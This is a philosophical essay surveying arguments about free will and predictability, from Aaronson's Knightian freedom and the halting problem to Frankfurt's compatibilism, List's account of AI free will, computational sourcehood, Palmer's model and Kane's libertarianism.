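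Several discoveries would refute the proposal. A machine that predicted people as reliably as astronomers predict comets would do so most directly. Neuroscientists could also find that quantum events take far too long to affect behaviour, such as a year rather than an acceptable ten seconds. They might find that any event large enough to affect a decision also leaves traces elsewhere, which a predictor could read instead, or that everything relevant to memory and thought happens on a scale that instruments can copy safely, with smaller events adding only noise with known probabilities. Physicists could also refute the proposal by tracing every relevant photon to a source, such as a lamp or a laser, whose condition a machine could have measured in advance.

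Partial success at prediction is not enough to show that people lack free will. Aaronson once wrote a simple program that asked people to press the G and H keys in any order they liked. It looked for patterns in their earlier choices and guessed the next key correctly about 70 per cent of the time. He takes this as a sign that people are bad at behaving randomly, a weakness advertisers have long exploited, and not as a threat to freedom. He thinks a machine that predicted most of what people do, but not their most important decisions, would only slightly weaken their sense of freedom.

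One might object that Ted had no more say over the Big Bang than over the dinosaurs. Aaronson borrows a reply from the philosopher Carl Hoefer. The basic equations of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so we may regard Ted's choice as fixing the earlier state of the photon, rather than the reverse. Aaronson allows this only for microscopic facts that have left no record, so Ted's choice can't determine whether a dinosaur once kicked a stone. The picture is consistent, as far as anyone knows, and it rejects the premise that the whole past is beyond our influence. But the equations equally allow us to say that the photon fixed Ted's choice, so they give no reason to prefer the version in which Ted is in control. Aaronson remains sceptical of the picture.

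### The gerbil

The proposal has to explain how brains differ from the many other things that are hard to predict. Aaronson thinks he can exclude the weather. Suppose a supercomputer gives a 23 per cent chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain day next year. Adding one butterfly might change whether the storm comes, but it would hardly change the 23 per cent, which already averages over a huge number of possible histories. But one small push to a neuron close to firing might change the odds of a decision that affects the rest of someone's life.

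He finds another objection more serious. In it, a deterministic computer runs a program that easily passes Turing's imitation game. Sensors send the computer the movements of a gerbil in a box, and the program uses them to break the tie when two options are roughly equal. If nobody could assign odds to the gerbil's movements, then nobody could assign odds to everything the program does, so the combination would be both intelligent and unpredictable in the Knightian sense. Disconnecting the gerbil would remove the program's capacity for freedom, even though the gerbil knew nothing about the decisions.

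Aaronson replies that the gerbil is best seen as part of the program's surroundings, because an engineer could swap it for another gerbil or an ordinary random number generator and the same program would still be running. In a brain, the source of unpredictability may be impossible to remove without altering the thinking. Tiny robots might try to record everything that matters about Ted's brain, but if some of it lay in fine quantum details, measuring those details would change them. Aaronson concedes that the smallest features relevant to thought could instead be far larger than the scale at which the no-cloning theorem matters, in which case a brain would be much like the computer and its gerbil.

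The two cases may differ in the way the reply describes, but the reply doesn't show why that difference should matter to freedom. Suppose an engineer rigs the equipment so that disconnecting this gerbil would wipe the program's memory. Nobody could then remove the gerbil and leave the program intact, but the gerbil's movements would have no more to do with the program's reasons than before.

The definition doesn't settle this because it takes a system's boundaries as given, and the answer for the same physical setup depends on where we draw them. If the system is the computer alone, the sensor signals are inputs that the predictor also receives, so the program is mechanistic. If the system also includes the box, it is as free as the gerbil.

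Aaronson also appeals to a thought experiment in which someone transfers all the large-scale information in your brain to a computer and destroys the original. People who would not expect to wake up as the computer must think that something about them lies in the details left behind. They may be right, but this intuition concerns who someone is, and a person could be impossible to copy without having any control over what they do. If Ted's leg jerked at moments to which nobody could assign odds, he would have no more control over it than if it jerked with a known probability. Requiring Knightian uncertainty therefore excludes the radium atom but does not exclude noise whose odds are unknown.

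### Predictions that defeat themselves

Some unpredictability comes from logic and would exist even in a deterministic world. *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* (Takács, 2024) illustrates this with a box that has a red bulb and a blue bulb. At 11:59 a superintelligent predictor must predict which bulb will be lit at noon by pressing its button. A simple circuit called the Negator detects which button was pressed and then lights the other bulb. The prediction is therefore always wrong, even though the predictor knows exactly how the circuit works and has unlimited computing power.

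Let p be 1 if the predictor presses blue and 0 if it presses red, and let e be 1 or 0 according to which bulb lights up. The circuit ensures that

e = 1 − p.

A correct prediction requires e = p. Combining this with e = 1 − p gives p = 1 − p, so p would have to be one half, but no button has that number. The prediction fails because announcing it changes the outcome.

People can behave like the Negator, but they don't have to. Suppose the beggar tells passers-by whether they will give him money or keep it. With two options, passers-by can react in four ways.

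| Person | Told "you will give" | Told "you will keep it" | Prediction that comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint | Gives | Gives | "You will give" |
| Materialist | Keeps | Keeps | "You will keep it" |
| Suggestible person | Gives | Keeps | Either |
| Contrary person | Keeps | Gives | Neither |

Only the contrary person makes it impossible to announce a correct prediction, and even then it may become possible if the beggar announces a probability. Suppose the contrary person gives with probability 1 − p when told that the chance of giving is p. If the beggar announces 50 per cent, the actual chance is also 50 per cent. Other contrary people may respond differently, but if the chance of giving varies smoothly with the announced figure, at least one figure must be correct. This is because an announced chance of 0 can't be higher than the actual chance and an announced chance of 1 can't be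 lower, so the two must be equal somewhere from 0 to 1. A contrary person can prevent this only by switching abruptly, for instance by always giving when the announced figure is below 50 per cent and never otherwise.

In 1960 the British brain researcher Donald MacKay made an argument that also applies to people who aren't contrary. If Ted's brain works like clockwork, scientists could calculate its future from its present state. But if Ted comes to believe their prediction, his brain changes, and the calculation no longer describes it. The scientists could allow for this and find a prediction that will be true if he believes it. But that prediction may be false if he doesn't believe it, and then he would be right to reject it. MacKay concluded that no such prediction is binding on Ted whether he accepts it or not, and called this the logical indeterminacy of a free choice.

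The argument is strong for complete descriptions of Ted's brain, because they include his beliefs, but it is weaker for predictions of what he does. Ted may read that he is about to fetch a beer and still fetch it. Takács seems to overlook this when she develops a later version of MacKay's argument. In her example, Peter reads a computer's prediction of his own decision. Reading it alters his brain, so she concludes that a different prediction has to replace it. But he may still reach the same decision. She shows that Peter can't safely assume he will make the same decision after reading the prediction, but not that he will always make a different one.

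### From the Negator to the halting problem

The Negator needs to detect a prediction, but a more powerful agent could work out the prediction for itself and then do the opposite. Turing used this idea to prove that the halting problem is uncomputable, meaning that no single program can tell in every case whether a given program will stop or run forever.

Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether a program stops on a given input. We could then write a program D that takes the description of any program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own description. D runs forever if H outputs "it stops" and stops if H outputs "it runs forever". If we give D its own description, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts. H's prediction is therefore wrong, so H can't exist.

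In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) applies Turing's argument to decisions and presents the result as a precise form of MacKay's idea. His "decider" is anything that receives a yes-or-no problem and works through it using rules a computer could follow. It may be a person, or a dog deciding whether to fight or flee. Turing's argument implies that no general method can determine, for every decider, whether it will reach a decision, let alone which one.

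Real deciders have limited time, so Lloyd adds a time limit and counts a failure to answer within it as No. We can then number the deciders and the problems and write each answer in a grid, which might begin like this.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Decider 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Decider 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Contrary decider | No | Yes | No |

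The contrary decider looks up the prediction for decider 1 on problem 1, decider 2 on problem 2 and so on, and gives the opposite answer each time. Suppose one method could predict every answer in the grid within the time limit. The contrary decider could use that method and still meet the limit, since reversing an answer takes almost no time. It would then be in the list, say at number 50. But on problem 50 it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So any method that correctly predicts every decider must sometimes take longer than the decider itself.

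Lloyd infers that nobody can know what Ted will decide without doing at least as much work as Ted, but the proof doesn't show that much. If a decider counts to a billion and then answers Yes to everything, anyone who knows its program can predict its answer immediately. Similarly, Lloyd's wife always knew that he would order the half plate of chile rellenos at a restaurant in Santa Fe, even though he used to study the menu at length first.

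The proof shows that no single predictor can be right about every decider, but it doesn't show that there is any decider whom no predictor could get right. If a contrary agent defeats one predictor, another predictor may still be right about that agent, although a different contrary agent will defeat the second predictor. Ted will also make only a finite number of yes-or-no decisions in his life, so a very short program could print a list of answers that matches them all. The difficulty is finding the right list in advance, and neither Turing's proof nor Lloyd's shows that this is impossible for Ted.

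### Does it matter if the prediction is secret?

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no physical system can fully predict itself, and took this as evidence that the universe is not deterministic. Michael Scriven followed in 1965 with an argument about people who act against predictions. According to Takács, the recent debate is about what causes the paradox. Rummens and Cuypers think it arises only if the predictor is inside the universe, the agent learns the prediction, and the agent acts against it. On their view, a being outside the universe could predict everything. Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to the halting problem, and argues that an outside predictor would also fail if it used a method that something inside the universe could carry out.

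These views apply to different cases. The Negator depends on detecting the button, so it can't act against a prediction that stays secret. The contrary program doesn't need to be told the prediction, but it has to run the predictor's method itself. In either case, the agent must obtain the prediction. If the predictor has information that Ted lacks, or uses a method that he couldn't finish in time, he can't deliberately do the opposite of what it predicts.

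Alice can put her prediction of Bob's choice in a sealed envelope and let him open it after he has chosen. Aaronson thinks the logical arguments lose most of their interest as a result. Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob has. If Bob takes n² steps on a problem of length n, a general predictor can predict his choice in about n^2.0001 steps. For a problem a million symbols long, that is about 0.14 per cent more steps, ignoring constant factors. If Alice's predictions were always right, Aaronson expects that Bob's idea of himself would change as much as if he had seen them beforehand.

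Even the speed of the prediction may not matter. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, imagine scientists who scan a cook called John and his apartment in the evening, then lock the scan and a computer in a safe. The computer calculates what John will make for breakfast. It may finish before he starts cooking or hours after he has eaten, but nothing he does in the morning can affect the result. If the calculation threatens his freedom, it does so equally either way. They therefore reject speed as the test and ask whether a successful simulation would have to reproduce his thoughts.

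Takács draws the larger conclusion that the paradox refutes "scientific determinism". But she defines this to include the claim that a predictor could calculate every event in advance. Determinism alone doesn't include that claim, so the paradox doesn't refute it. The Negator is itself deterministic, since its behaviour follows from its wiring and the predictor's choice of button.

Scholars also disagree about whether the paradox supports free will. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, observes that most of us think we could adopt a policy of acting against any prediction we heard, and that nothing would stop us from carrying it out. She defends this kind of freedom with an argument adapted from Scriven. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, rejects this way of supporting compatibilism. In a review of that paper, Dzhafarov disagrees with Syrakos.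 Dzhafarov imagines an all-knowing demon trying to predict whether it will itself move in exactly one hour. Since it can defy whatever it predicts, it falls into "predictive paralysis". He accepts that this alone would be only a version of the liar paradox, unrelated to free will, but he thinks there is more to it.

The Negator strongly supports Syrakos's side. It carries out Ismael's policy perfectly with a sensor and two bulbs, yet nobody would say it has free will. Lloyd's own test requires more than contrariness, and it assesses whether something is likely to *believe* that it has free will. To pass, something must make decisions, reason by rules that a computer could follow, be able to simulate itself and others at least in part, and be unable to predict its own decisions. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to simulate anything. Lloyd suggests that a telephone's operating system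 could pass without being conscious.

A person who adopts Ismael's policy differs from the Negator because she understands the prediction and has a reason for defying it. She would still have both if the prediction stayed in its envelope. The saint also has understanding and a reason for what she does, yet she gives the beggar his money even after he has told her that she will.

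## Can a fully determined choice be free?

The saint understands why she gives and approves of doing so. Compatibilists think this kind of understanding and approval could make her free even if the distant past determined that she would give the beggar money this morning. They still require control for freedom, but they don't require that the past leave the choice open.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) describes two ideas of control. In the first, people control what they do when they can choose between alternatives. In the second, they control what they do when they are the source of it, as a person is the source of reaching for a beer but not of their heartbeat. Determinism seems to threaten both, because it allows only one future given the actual past, and it places sufficient conditions for every act in a time before the agent was born. Nearly all compatibilists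 admit that nobody in a deterministic world is the *ultimate* source of anything, so they have to explain what lesser kind of source is good enough.

Hobbes thought people were free when nothing stopped them from doing what they wanted. That makes Ted the alcoholic free, because nothing stops him from going to the fridge for a drink. Later compatibilists looked instead at how his craving relates to the rest of his mind.

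### Wanting to want a drink

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people are distinguished by their ability to have desires about their own desires. Ted may want a drink, and he may also want that desire to move him, or want it not to. Frankfurt called this second desire a second-order volition, and he called a creature without any such volitions a "wanton". A wanton addict may have conflicting desires to take the drug and to stay sober, but he doesn't care which one he acts on.

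The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to stay clean, but he takes the drug anyway. Frankfurt describes him as moved by "a force other than his own" in a passage that appears in course notes from Pomona College. The willing addict is just as dependent on the drug but is glad to be. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever was necessary to get his craving back if it ever faded.

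According to Scanlon, Frankfurt holds that the willing addict acts freely and is responsible for taking the drug, but lacks free will. The addict would have the craving whether he wanted it or not, so it is only a coincidence that he has the will he wants. Free will requires that he be able to have the will he wants. Determinism doesn't rule out this ability. Ted has it if his wish to be sober is what makes his desire for water stronger than his desire for beer, even if the past fixed both the wish and its effect.

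Suppose the saint wants generosity to move her and the materialist is proud of his greed. On Frankfurt's theory, both act freely, but whether they have free will depends on whether they could change if they came to want a different character. If the saint could not become less generous even if she decided that people were exploiting her, she is like the willing addict, with generosity in place of the drug. A materialist who could reform if he wanted to would then have more free will than she does. The theory therefore lets us distinguish between two equally predictable people without first deciding which of them is good.

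In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson asked why second-order desires should have any special authority. Ted's wish to be sober is itself a desire, and he may want to be rid of it, perhaps because he suspects that it is only his mother's nagging. That would be a third-order desire, which could be questioned in the same way. Frankfurt had argued that a person can end the series with a "decisive commitment", but Watson thought this was arbitrary. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later admitted his account of this commitment was "terribly obscure".

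Frankfurt later answered the regress differently. He came to think that people identify with a desire when they are satisfied with it and have no interest in changing it. He compared them to someone checking a sum, who could go on checking forever but can stop without being arbitrary once confident that another check would give the same result. This is a reasonable answer, but people can be satisfied for bad reasons. Ted may be at peace with his drinking because drink has worn away his ambition. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) argues that we also need to know how a person came to be satisfied, since satisfaction that merely happens to someone can't make them free.

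### Would they respond to a reason?

Fischer and Ravizza, who disputed Wolf's asymmetry between good and bad acts, developed an account of their own in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. It focuses on the mechanism that actually produces an act, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible urge. An agent has "guidance control" if the mechanism responds to reasons and is the agent's own.

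To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, one keeps the mechanism the same and imagines different situations. An agent using it must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral reasons. In at least one situation, the agent must also have sufficient reason to act differently and do so for that reason. These situations need never occur, so a determined agent can pass the test. Similarly, a smoke alarm is in working order if it would sound in smoke, even if the past has already settled that there will be no fire.

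The saint gives on every ordinary morning, but she would probably keep her money if the beggar meant to buy poison with it. A compulsive giver would hand it over anyway. The materialist would no doubt give if he learned that the beggar repaid gifts tenfold, but that shows only that he responds to reasons of self-interest. To blame him, Fischer and Ravizza would also need to know that he can recognise the beggar's hunger as a reason. The beggar can't learn any of this from what they do on ordinary mornings, but he could learn some of it by changing his story.

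Addiction is harder for the account. Ted the alcoholic might put down his glass if the house caught fire. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any, which is difficult to believe of a craving. They could say that the fire would trigger a different mechanism, but then they need a principled way to tell mechanisms apart.

Manipulation is a problem for Frankfurt as well. Suppose a surgeon rewires the materialist's brain while he sleeps, and he wakes up a saint. He responds to reasons, wants generosity to motivate him and is satisfied with his new character. Clech (2026), in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, observes that such an agent may be rational and free from immediate coercion, yet many people feel that something is missing. The origin of his character bothers them.

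Fischer and Ravizza can reply that the new mechanism is not yet his. In their view, people make a mechanism their own over time, by coming to see themselves as the source of what it does and as fair targets for praise and blame. But the surgeon could instead have designed him before birth, so that he grew up normally and became a saint as planned. He would then have had no earlier character to override, and his life could match that of an ordinary saint in a deterministic world.

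Compatibilists must then find some other difference or accept that the designed saint is free. Frankfurt accepted that the saint is free, holding that the origin of people's desires doesn't matter once they identify with them. His position is consistent, and some of the resistance to it may come from our disapproval of the surgeon. But accepting it means giving up an intuition that many people hold strongly.

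### List's three conditions

Frankfurt and many other compatibilists say that freedom doesn't require alternatives. List disagrees and gives three conditions that he takes to be jointly necessary and sufficient for free will.

- **Intentional agency.** The agent acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** The agent has different courses of action to choose from.
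- **Causal control.** The agent's intentions make the difference to what it does. Without the intention it would not have acted, and with the same intention in similar circumstances it would have acted again.

The conditions don't require control over everything that shaped the agent's character. List points out that judges never require it either. They ask whether the defendant planned the crime or was sleepwalking.

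List illustrates the need for alternatives with Martin Luther, who is said to have told his accusers, "Here I stand; I can do no other". The philosopher Daniel Dennett considered this a free choice even though Luther had no alternative. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. The same seems true of the saint and the materialist. Both could act against their values but are unwilling to, so both choose freely.

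To fit these alternatives into a deterministic world, List distinguishes levels of description. Suppose that 100 equally likely arrangements of Ted's brain cells would all count as the same state of mind, in which he is thirsty but wants to see the penalty kick. The laws of physics take 64 of them to his getting up and 36 to his staying put. Then

Pr(gets up | state of mind) = 0.64,

Pr(gets up | exact physical state) = 0 or 1.

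Both courses are open at the level of psychology, which is where List thinks free will belongs, although physics leaves only one.

In *No Easy Compatibilism*, Cyr and Gilley (2025) object that Ted was in only one of the 100 arrangements. If we hold that fact and the laws fixed, he had only one possible future. The other futures appear only when we ignore part of the actual past. Some compatibilists openly say that if Ted had acted differently, the past would have been different, and they accept that this is hard to believe. Cyr and Gilley complain that List relies on a similar claim without defending it.

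List objects that the consequence argument mixes levels, because it concerns whether people have a choice about facts of physics. Cyr and Gilley reply that we can sensibly ask whether anyone has a choice about there being beer in the fridge, which isn't a psychological fact either. If so, we can ask the same about an electron in a collider. This reply seems right. List has identified a useful sense of "could have", but the consequence argument relies on a different one.

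Suppose that all 100 arrangements of the saint's brain lead to her giving. Counting arrangements then leaves her no alternative even at the level of psychology, although List's treatment of Luther implies that she has one. List could answer with another of his arguments, that explaining an act as a choice already assumes the agent has options to compare. But the agent may be unable to take one of those options. Ted the alcoholic, for example, may carefully compare drinking with not drinking even if he can't stop himself from drinking.

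### What the conditions imply for AI

List developed this version of his account to ask whether AI systems can have free will, and he concludes that in principle they can. Their algorithms may be deterministic, but that doesn't rule out free will, because he treats their alternatives the same way as Ted's. Mindless chips don't rule it out either, since neurons are also mindless. The free will would belong to the whole system, not to the computer that runs it.

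A chess computer doesn't qualify, because a rule that takes each position to the next explains its behaviour just as well as saying that it chooses the move it ranks highest. List concedes that the rule may not remove choice from the explanation if it has to mention the computer's objective. A more complex system could qualify if explaining its behaviour without goals and choices became unworkable in practice.

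Whether large language models can have free will depends largely on whether they have stable states that work like beliefs. Critics doubt that they do, because the models can give inconsistent answers to different prompts. As evidence for such states, List cites a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found units in language models that reliably encoded places and dates. He leaves open whether any existing system meets all three conditions, and he denies that free will requires consciousness. A system that acts only when prompted could have free will while it is working, much as a hibernating animal is an agent only part of the time.

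List's condition of causal control offers an answer to the objection that this test makes free will depend on the limits of whoever is doing the explaining. According to the objection, a being who could follow every neuron might have no practical need to think of Ted as choosing anything. But Ted would still have fetched the beer if a few of his neurons had fired differently, and he would not have fetched it if he had intended to stay. His intention makes the difference, and even that being would miss this by describing only the neurons.

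### Decisions without shortcuts

Several authors have tried to use the theory of computation to define more precisely what it means for an agent to be the source of an act. They begin with an idea from *A New Kind of Science* (2002) by the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram.

Astronomers can predict the orbit of a gas planet without following its molecules, because Kepler's laws provide a shortcut. Wolfram argued that many systems allow no shortcut. His main examples are cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which a simple rule determines each row from the one before. For some rules, the only way to find the thousandth row seems to be to work out the 999 before it. Wolfram called such processes computationally irreducible. He suspected that human behaviour is irreducible too, and that this is "the ultimate origin of the apparent freedom of human will".

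The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord focused on the word "apparent". Krumm and Müller report that he thought Wolfram might have explained why people seem free, but not whether they are. The objection is sound. If nobody can work out Ted's decision faster than Ted can, he and his friends have to wait for it, but that doesn't give him any control over it. Observers of a cellular automaton have to wait too. Lloyd's argument that no general method can always be faster than the decider has the same limitation.

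### The cook's late wife

Krumm and Müller wanted a computational idea that applied to freedom itself. They returned to John, the cook whose breakfast a computer predicts inside a locked safe. One morning John remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The computer has predicted "omelette". If its method had nothing to do with his wife, John has reason to worry that his memory of her played no part in his choice. But perhaps the computer could predict his choice only by going through a counterpart of that memory. Then, if we identify John with the pattern of his thoughts rather than the matter in his apartment, the safe contained another copy of John making the decision.

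A process is called the *computational source* of its outputs if successful predictions of them, fast or slow, must typically contain a step-by-step image of the process. Irreducibility rules out fast predictions, while this definition also restricts how slow ones can work.

Their conjecture is about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A universal machine U can reproduce the output of any other machine T when it receives a description of T, written p_T, and T's input x:

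U(p_T, x) = T(x).

The conjecture is that, for most machines T, every universal machine predicts what T does by some form of step-by-step simulation. If this is true and John is like a typical T, any computer that can predict everyone will have to reproduce his thoughts step by step in some form.

Krumm and Müller showed that a standard textbook machine works in this way. One can read each state of the machine it is simulating from its memory at the right moments. They also showed that the conjecture is false if it covers every T. For example, T might calculate an enormous prime number, discard it and print nothing. A universal machine could recognise the description of T and stop at once, without calculating the prime or printing anything.

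A more cautious version of the conjecture allows such exceptions, but it needs a rule for when one machine's memory contains an image of another's steps, and several such rules have been tried.

| Permitted ways of reading the image | Result |
|---|---|
| Any method that a computer could carry out | A machine that only counts seconds would "simulate" every other machine, because the reading method could do the whole calculation itself. |
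| Only methods whose running time is proportional to the amount they read | The counting machine still passes. |
| Only methods that are simple in an intuitive sense | A universal machine could simulate John faithfully but encrypt its memory, so that no simple method could read it. |
| Methods that match similar states of T with similar states of U | In the simplest version the counting machine fails, as it should, but "similar" still needs a suitable general definition. |

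The argument about encryption is informal and depends on three assumptions. Krumm and Müller proposed the last version as the most promising and left the conjecture open.

Even if someone proved it, the saint might be an exception. She may deliberate at length each morning, but a predictor could print "gives" without representing any of her thoughts, just as the universal machine could skip the prime number. She would then be less clearly the source of her generosity than a waverer is of his choices. A defender could answer that the predictor must also be right about unusual mornings, such as the one when the beggar wants poison. To predict those too, it would probably have to represent her reasons in some way. On this reading, computational sourcehood comes close to Fischer and Ravizza's responsiveness to reasons.

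Sourcehood doesn't exclude compulsion, though. An accurate simulation of Ted the alcoholic would have to include his craving, so he would count as the source of his drinking. Krumm and Müller also expect a large variety of computational processes to have sourcehood, so it can't by itself separate people from complicated machines. They present sourcehood as one aspect of free will.

*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) defines computational sourcehood similarly but adds biological conditions, such as harnessing energy to maintain oneself. Azadi also argues that any autonomous agent able to pursue arbitrary goals could run any computer program. Turing's halting problem then implies that no general method can answer every question about what such an agent will eventually do. But this depends on what someone could set the agent up to compute, and it doesn't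 make Ted's next trip to the fridge unpredictable. A programmable computer with unlimited memory could also run any program, yet Azadi denies that AI systems can have genuine agency, relying on a separate argument by the biologist Johannes Jaeger.

The paper's definition of irreducibility also contains a mistake. It requires that, for almost every input, the shortest program that turns the input into the output be about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But the process is itself such a program, and its length stays the same no matter how many steps it runs. A one-page program can calculate the trillionth digit of π, though it takes a very long time to run. The definition therefore excludes every process whose running time keeps growing, including the ones it was meant to describe.

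Clech raises a more basic objection to computational sourcehood. Suppose a fixed rule in Ted's brain turns each situation into an act. The rule may express his values, and predicting him may require simulating it. But if the state of the world before he acts settles what the rule will produce, he is still not the ultimate source of the act. This holds even if the rule takes longer to run than the age of the universe, because the act is still determined.

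That is correct, but it follows from Clech's definition of an ultimate source, which requires that earlier causes do not fix the act. He doesn't claim to refute compatibilism, and he accepts that determined agents can deserve practical praise and blame. A compatibilist can agree with every step and reply that, to choose freely, John needed his memory of his wife to help produce the omelette but didn't need to be an ultimate source.

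### Details that arrive just in time

The physicist Tim Palmer hopes to satisfy people who want more than this while keeping determinism. His model in *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* begins with billiard balls. If a ball of radius R travels a distance l between collisions, an error Δθ₀ in its initial direction grows after N collisions to about

Δθ_N ≈ (l/R)^N Δθ₀.

Palmer estimates that an error as small as the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, would make the ball's direction completely uncertain after about 16 collisions. Physicists doubt that anyone could measure anything smaller. Palmer assumes that details below this length constantly influence larger things, including brains.

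He then represents the state of the world as a row of digits, with the smallest details on the left. At each step the row moves one place to the right, so that a detail too small to measure becomes large enough to matter:

X₁₇ | X₁₆ X₁₅ … X₁ X₀

X₁₈ | X₁₇ X₁₆ … X₂ X₁

The digits to the right of the bar describe scales above the Planck length. In the usual picture, the Big Bang fixed the whole infinite row. Palmer proposes that each digit to the left of the bar gets its value only just before it affects the larger world. Nobody observing the larger world could tell the difference. But Ted's choice on Saturday may depend on a digit that had no value until Saturday, in which case the Big Bang did not determine his choice.

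An observer cannot distinguish these digits from noise, so Palmer needs to explain how an agent could control their effect. He borrows stochastic rounding. A computer that rounds 0.4 to the nearest whole number always gets 0, so ten such numbers add up to 0 instead of 4. With stochastic rounding, it gets 1 with a probability of 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so the total is right on average. In the same way, Ted's past experience sets a number c between 0 and 1, which determines how his brain turns the incoming digits into a decision. Palmer gives the following rules for two binary digits of noise, where 1 means "fetch a beer" and 0 means "stay".

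| c | Noise 00 | Noise 01 | Noise 10 | Noise 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If Ted doesn't care whether he has a beer, c is 1/2 and the noise determines his choice. If he badly wants one, c is close to 1 and the noise has little effect on it. Palmer thinks this way of deciding evolved because it saves energy and prevents animals from hesitating when a predator is near.

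He also claims that if you think there is a 40 per cent chance that accepting a job abroad is the better option, it is rational to accept such offers 40 per cent of the time. But you would then choose correctly only 0.4² + 0.6² = 52 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if you always declined. His strategy could be better only if occasionally accepting brought some other benefit, such as experience or an unusually large reward.

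Palmer says he has "modified the notion of initialisation but not of determinism". Whether that is true depends on what the late digits are. If they are part of the world's state before they have values, that state doesn't fix the future, and the model is indeterministic in the ordinary sense. If they had their values all along, the model is deterministic, but then the past settled Ted's choice and the consequence argument applies. Palmer treats the digits as inputs from outside space and time as we know them, and his rule turns each input into exactly one result. But by that standard, any chance process would be deterministic if we described each chance event as an input.

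The model gives a clear meaning to the claim that Ted could have done otherwise. A different digit on Saturday would have kept him on the sofa and left the rest of the world as it was, including c. In the usual picture, it is hard to find a change to the Big Bang that would alter only one decision. But Ted doesn't choose the digit. If we replay his decision with the same character, experience and c, any difference in what he does comes from the noise. Nor does c seem to give him control, since it comes from his past experience and his genes.

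The saint and the materialist are also a problem for the model. Both have complete control by Palmer's measure, because the noise never affects what they do. Yet Palmer treats a value of c close to 1 as a reason to excuse people from moral responsibility, such as a small child who fires his father's gun or a man whose brain tumour leads him to kill. He holds a healthy man who shoots a stranger for fun responsible because he presumes that the man's c was well below 1, so the man might not have fired. By that test, a wholehearted murderer would be less responsible than a hesitant one.

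The conflict between freedom and control also remains. When c is 0.9, the late digits leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether Ted gets up, and he controls none of it. When c is 1, they leave no uncertainty, and his decision no longer depends on whether they got their values on Saturday or at the Big Bang.

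## Can a choice be neither determined nor random?

Many libertarians object that models like Palmer's leave out the person who decides. They think that when the past leaves a choice open, Ted himself settles it. They then have to explain how this differs from two things being possible and one of them happening.

### The agent as the cause

The most direct explanation is agent causation. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that people have an active power to produce an act or not, and that the cause of a free act is the person rather than any event inside the person. Roderick Chisholm revived the idea in the 1960s. When a man pushes a stone with a stick, the stick moves the stone, his hand moves the stick, and events in his brain move his hand. According to Chisholm, if the man acts freely, he himself causes at least one of those brain events, and nothing causes him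 to do so.

On this view, Ted caused his decision, but no earlier state of the world made him cause it. Critics find this kind of causation mysterious. Ted was on the sofa all afternoon, so if the cause was simply Ted, it is hard to see why he decided at a quarter past three. Timothy O'Connor, a contemporary defender of the view, treats the agent's power as basic but allows reasons to make some decisions more likely than others, so Ted's growing thirst can help explain the timing. The philosopher Randolph Clarke argued in 1993 that agent causation is the same relation as ordinary causation and differs only in what does the causing. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) adopts Clarke's suggestion.

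These replies make agent causation less strange, but they don't remove the problem of luck. Even if Alice herself was the cause in every one of van Inwagen's replays, that doesn't explain why she caused a lie in one and not in another. Defenders answer that control consists in causing the decision, and that asking what made her exercise it one way is asking for a determining cause. That is a fair reply to the demand for a complete explanation, but it requires accepting that an agent can have control when nothing about her explains how she used it.

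In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Galen Strawson (1994) objects to any self that stands apart from a person's character, much as Hobart did. He argues that such a self must still decide as it does either because of the way it is or partly by chance, and that Ted is not ultimately responsible for the way it is or for chance.

### Struggles that form a character

Robert Kane tried to defend libertarianism without a special kind of cause. He thought people sometimes shape themselves through what he later called self-forming actions. As Strawson explains the theory, these happen when people face a hard choice between options that their characters incline them to consider, typically duty and desire. Suppose Ted has promised to drive his daughter home and badly wants a drink. He tries to keep his promise, but his effort is partly indeterministic, so neither his character nor the effort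 determines the outcome. Either outcome changes what sort of person he is. His later acts can then be free even when they follow from his character without a struggle, because he helped to form that character.

Under Kane's theory, the saint can be free even if she now gives without hesitation, provided that she became generous through struggles of this kind. The materialist can be equally free if he had to overcome his pity many times before it stopped troubling him. A woman who had always been kind and never had to try would be less free than either. The beggar would therefore need to know their life histories to judge their freedom, which he cannot infer from their behaviour this morning.

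Strawson asks why a person whose effort succeeds isn't just lucky. If two Teds with the same character make the same effort, but one drives his daughter home and the other opens a beer, the difference between them is due to chance. It is hard to see how that difference could make one deserve praise and the other blame.

Kane answered that chance can interfere with an effort without taking away responsibility for its success. A man who swings his arm at a glass table, intending to break it, may have only an even chance of succeeding because of random events in his nerves. If the glass breaks, he can't excuse himself by saying that it might not have. Kane thought that a person torn between two choices is trying to make both, so whichever effort succeeds, they have done something they were trying to do.

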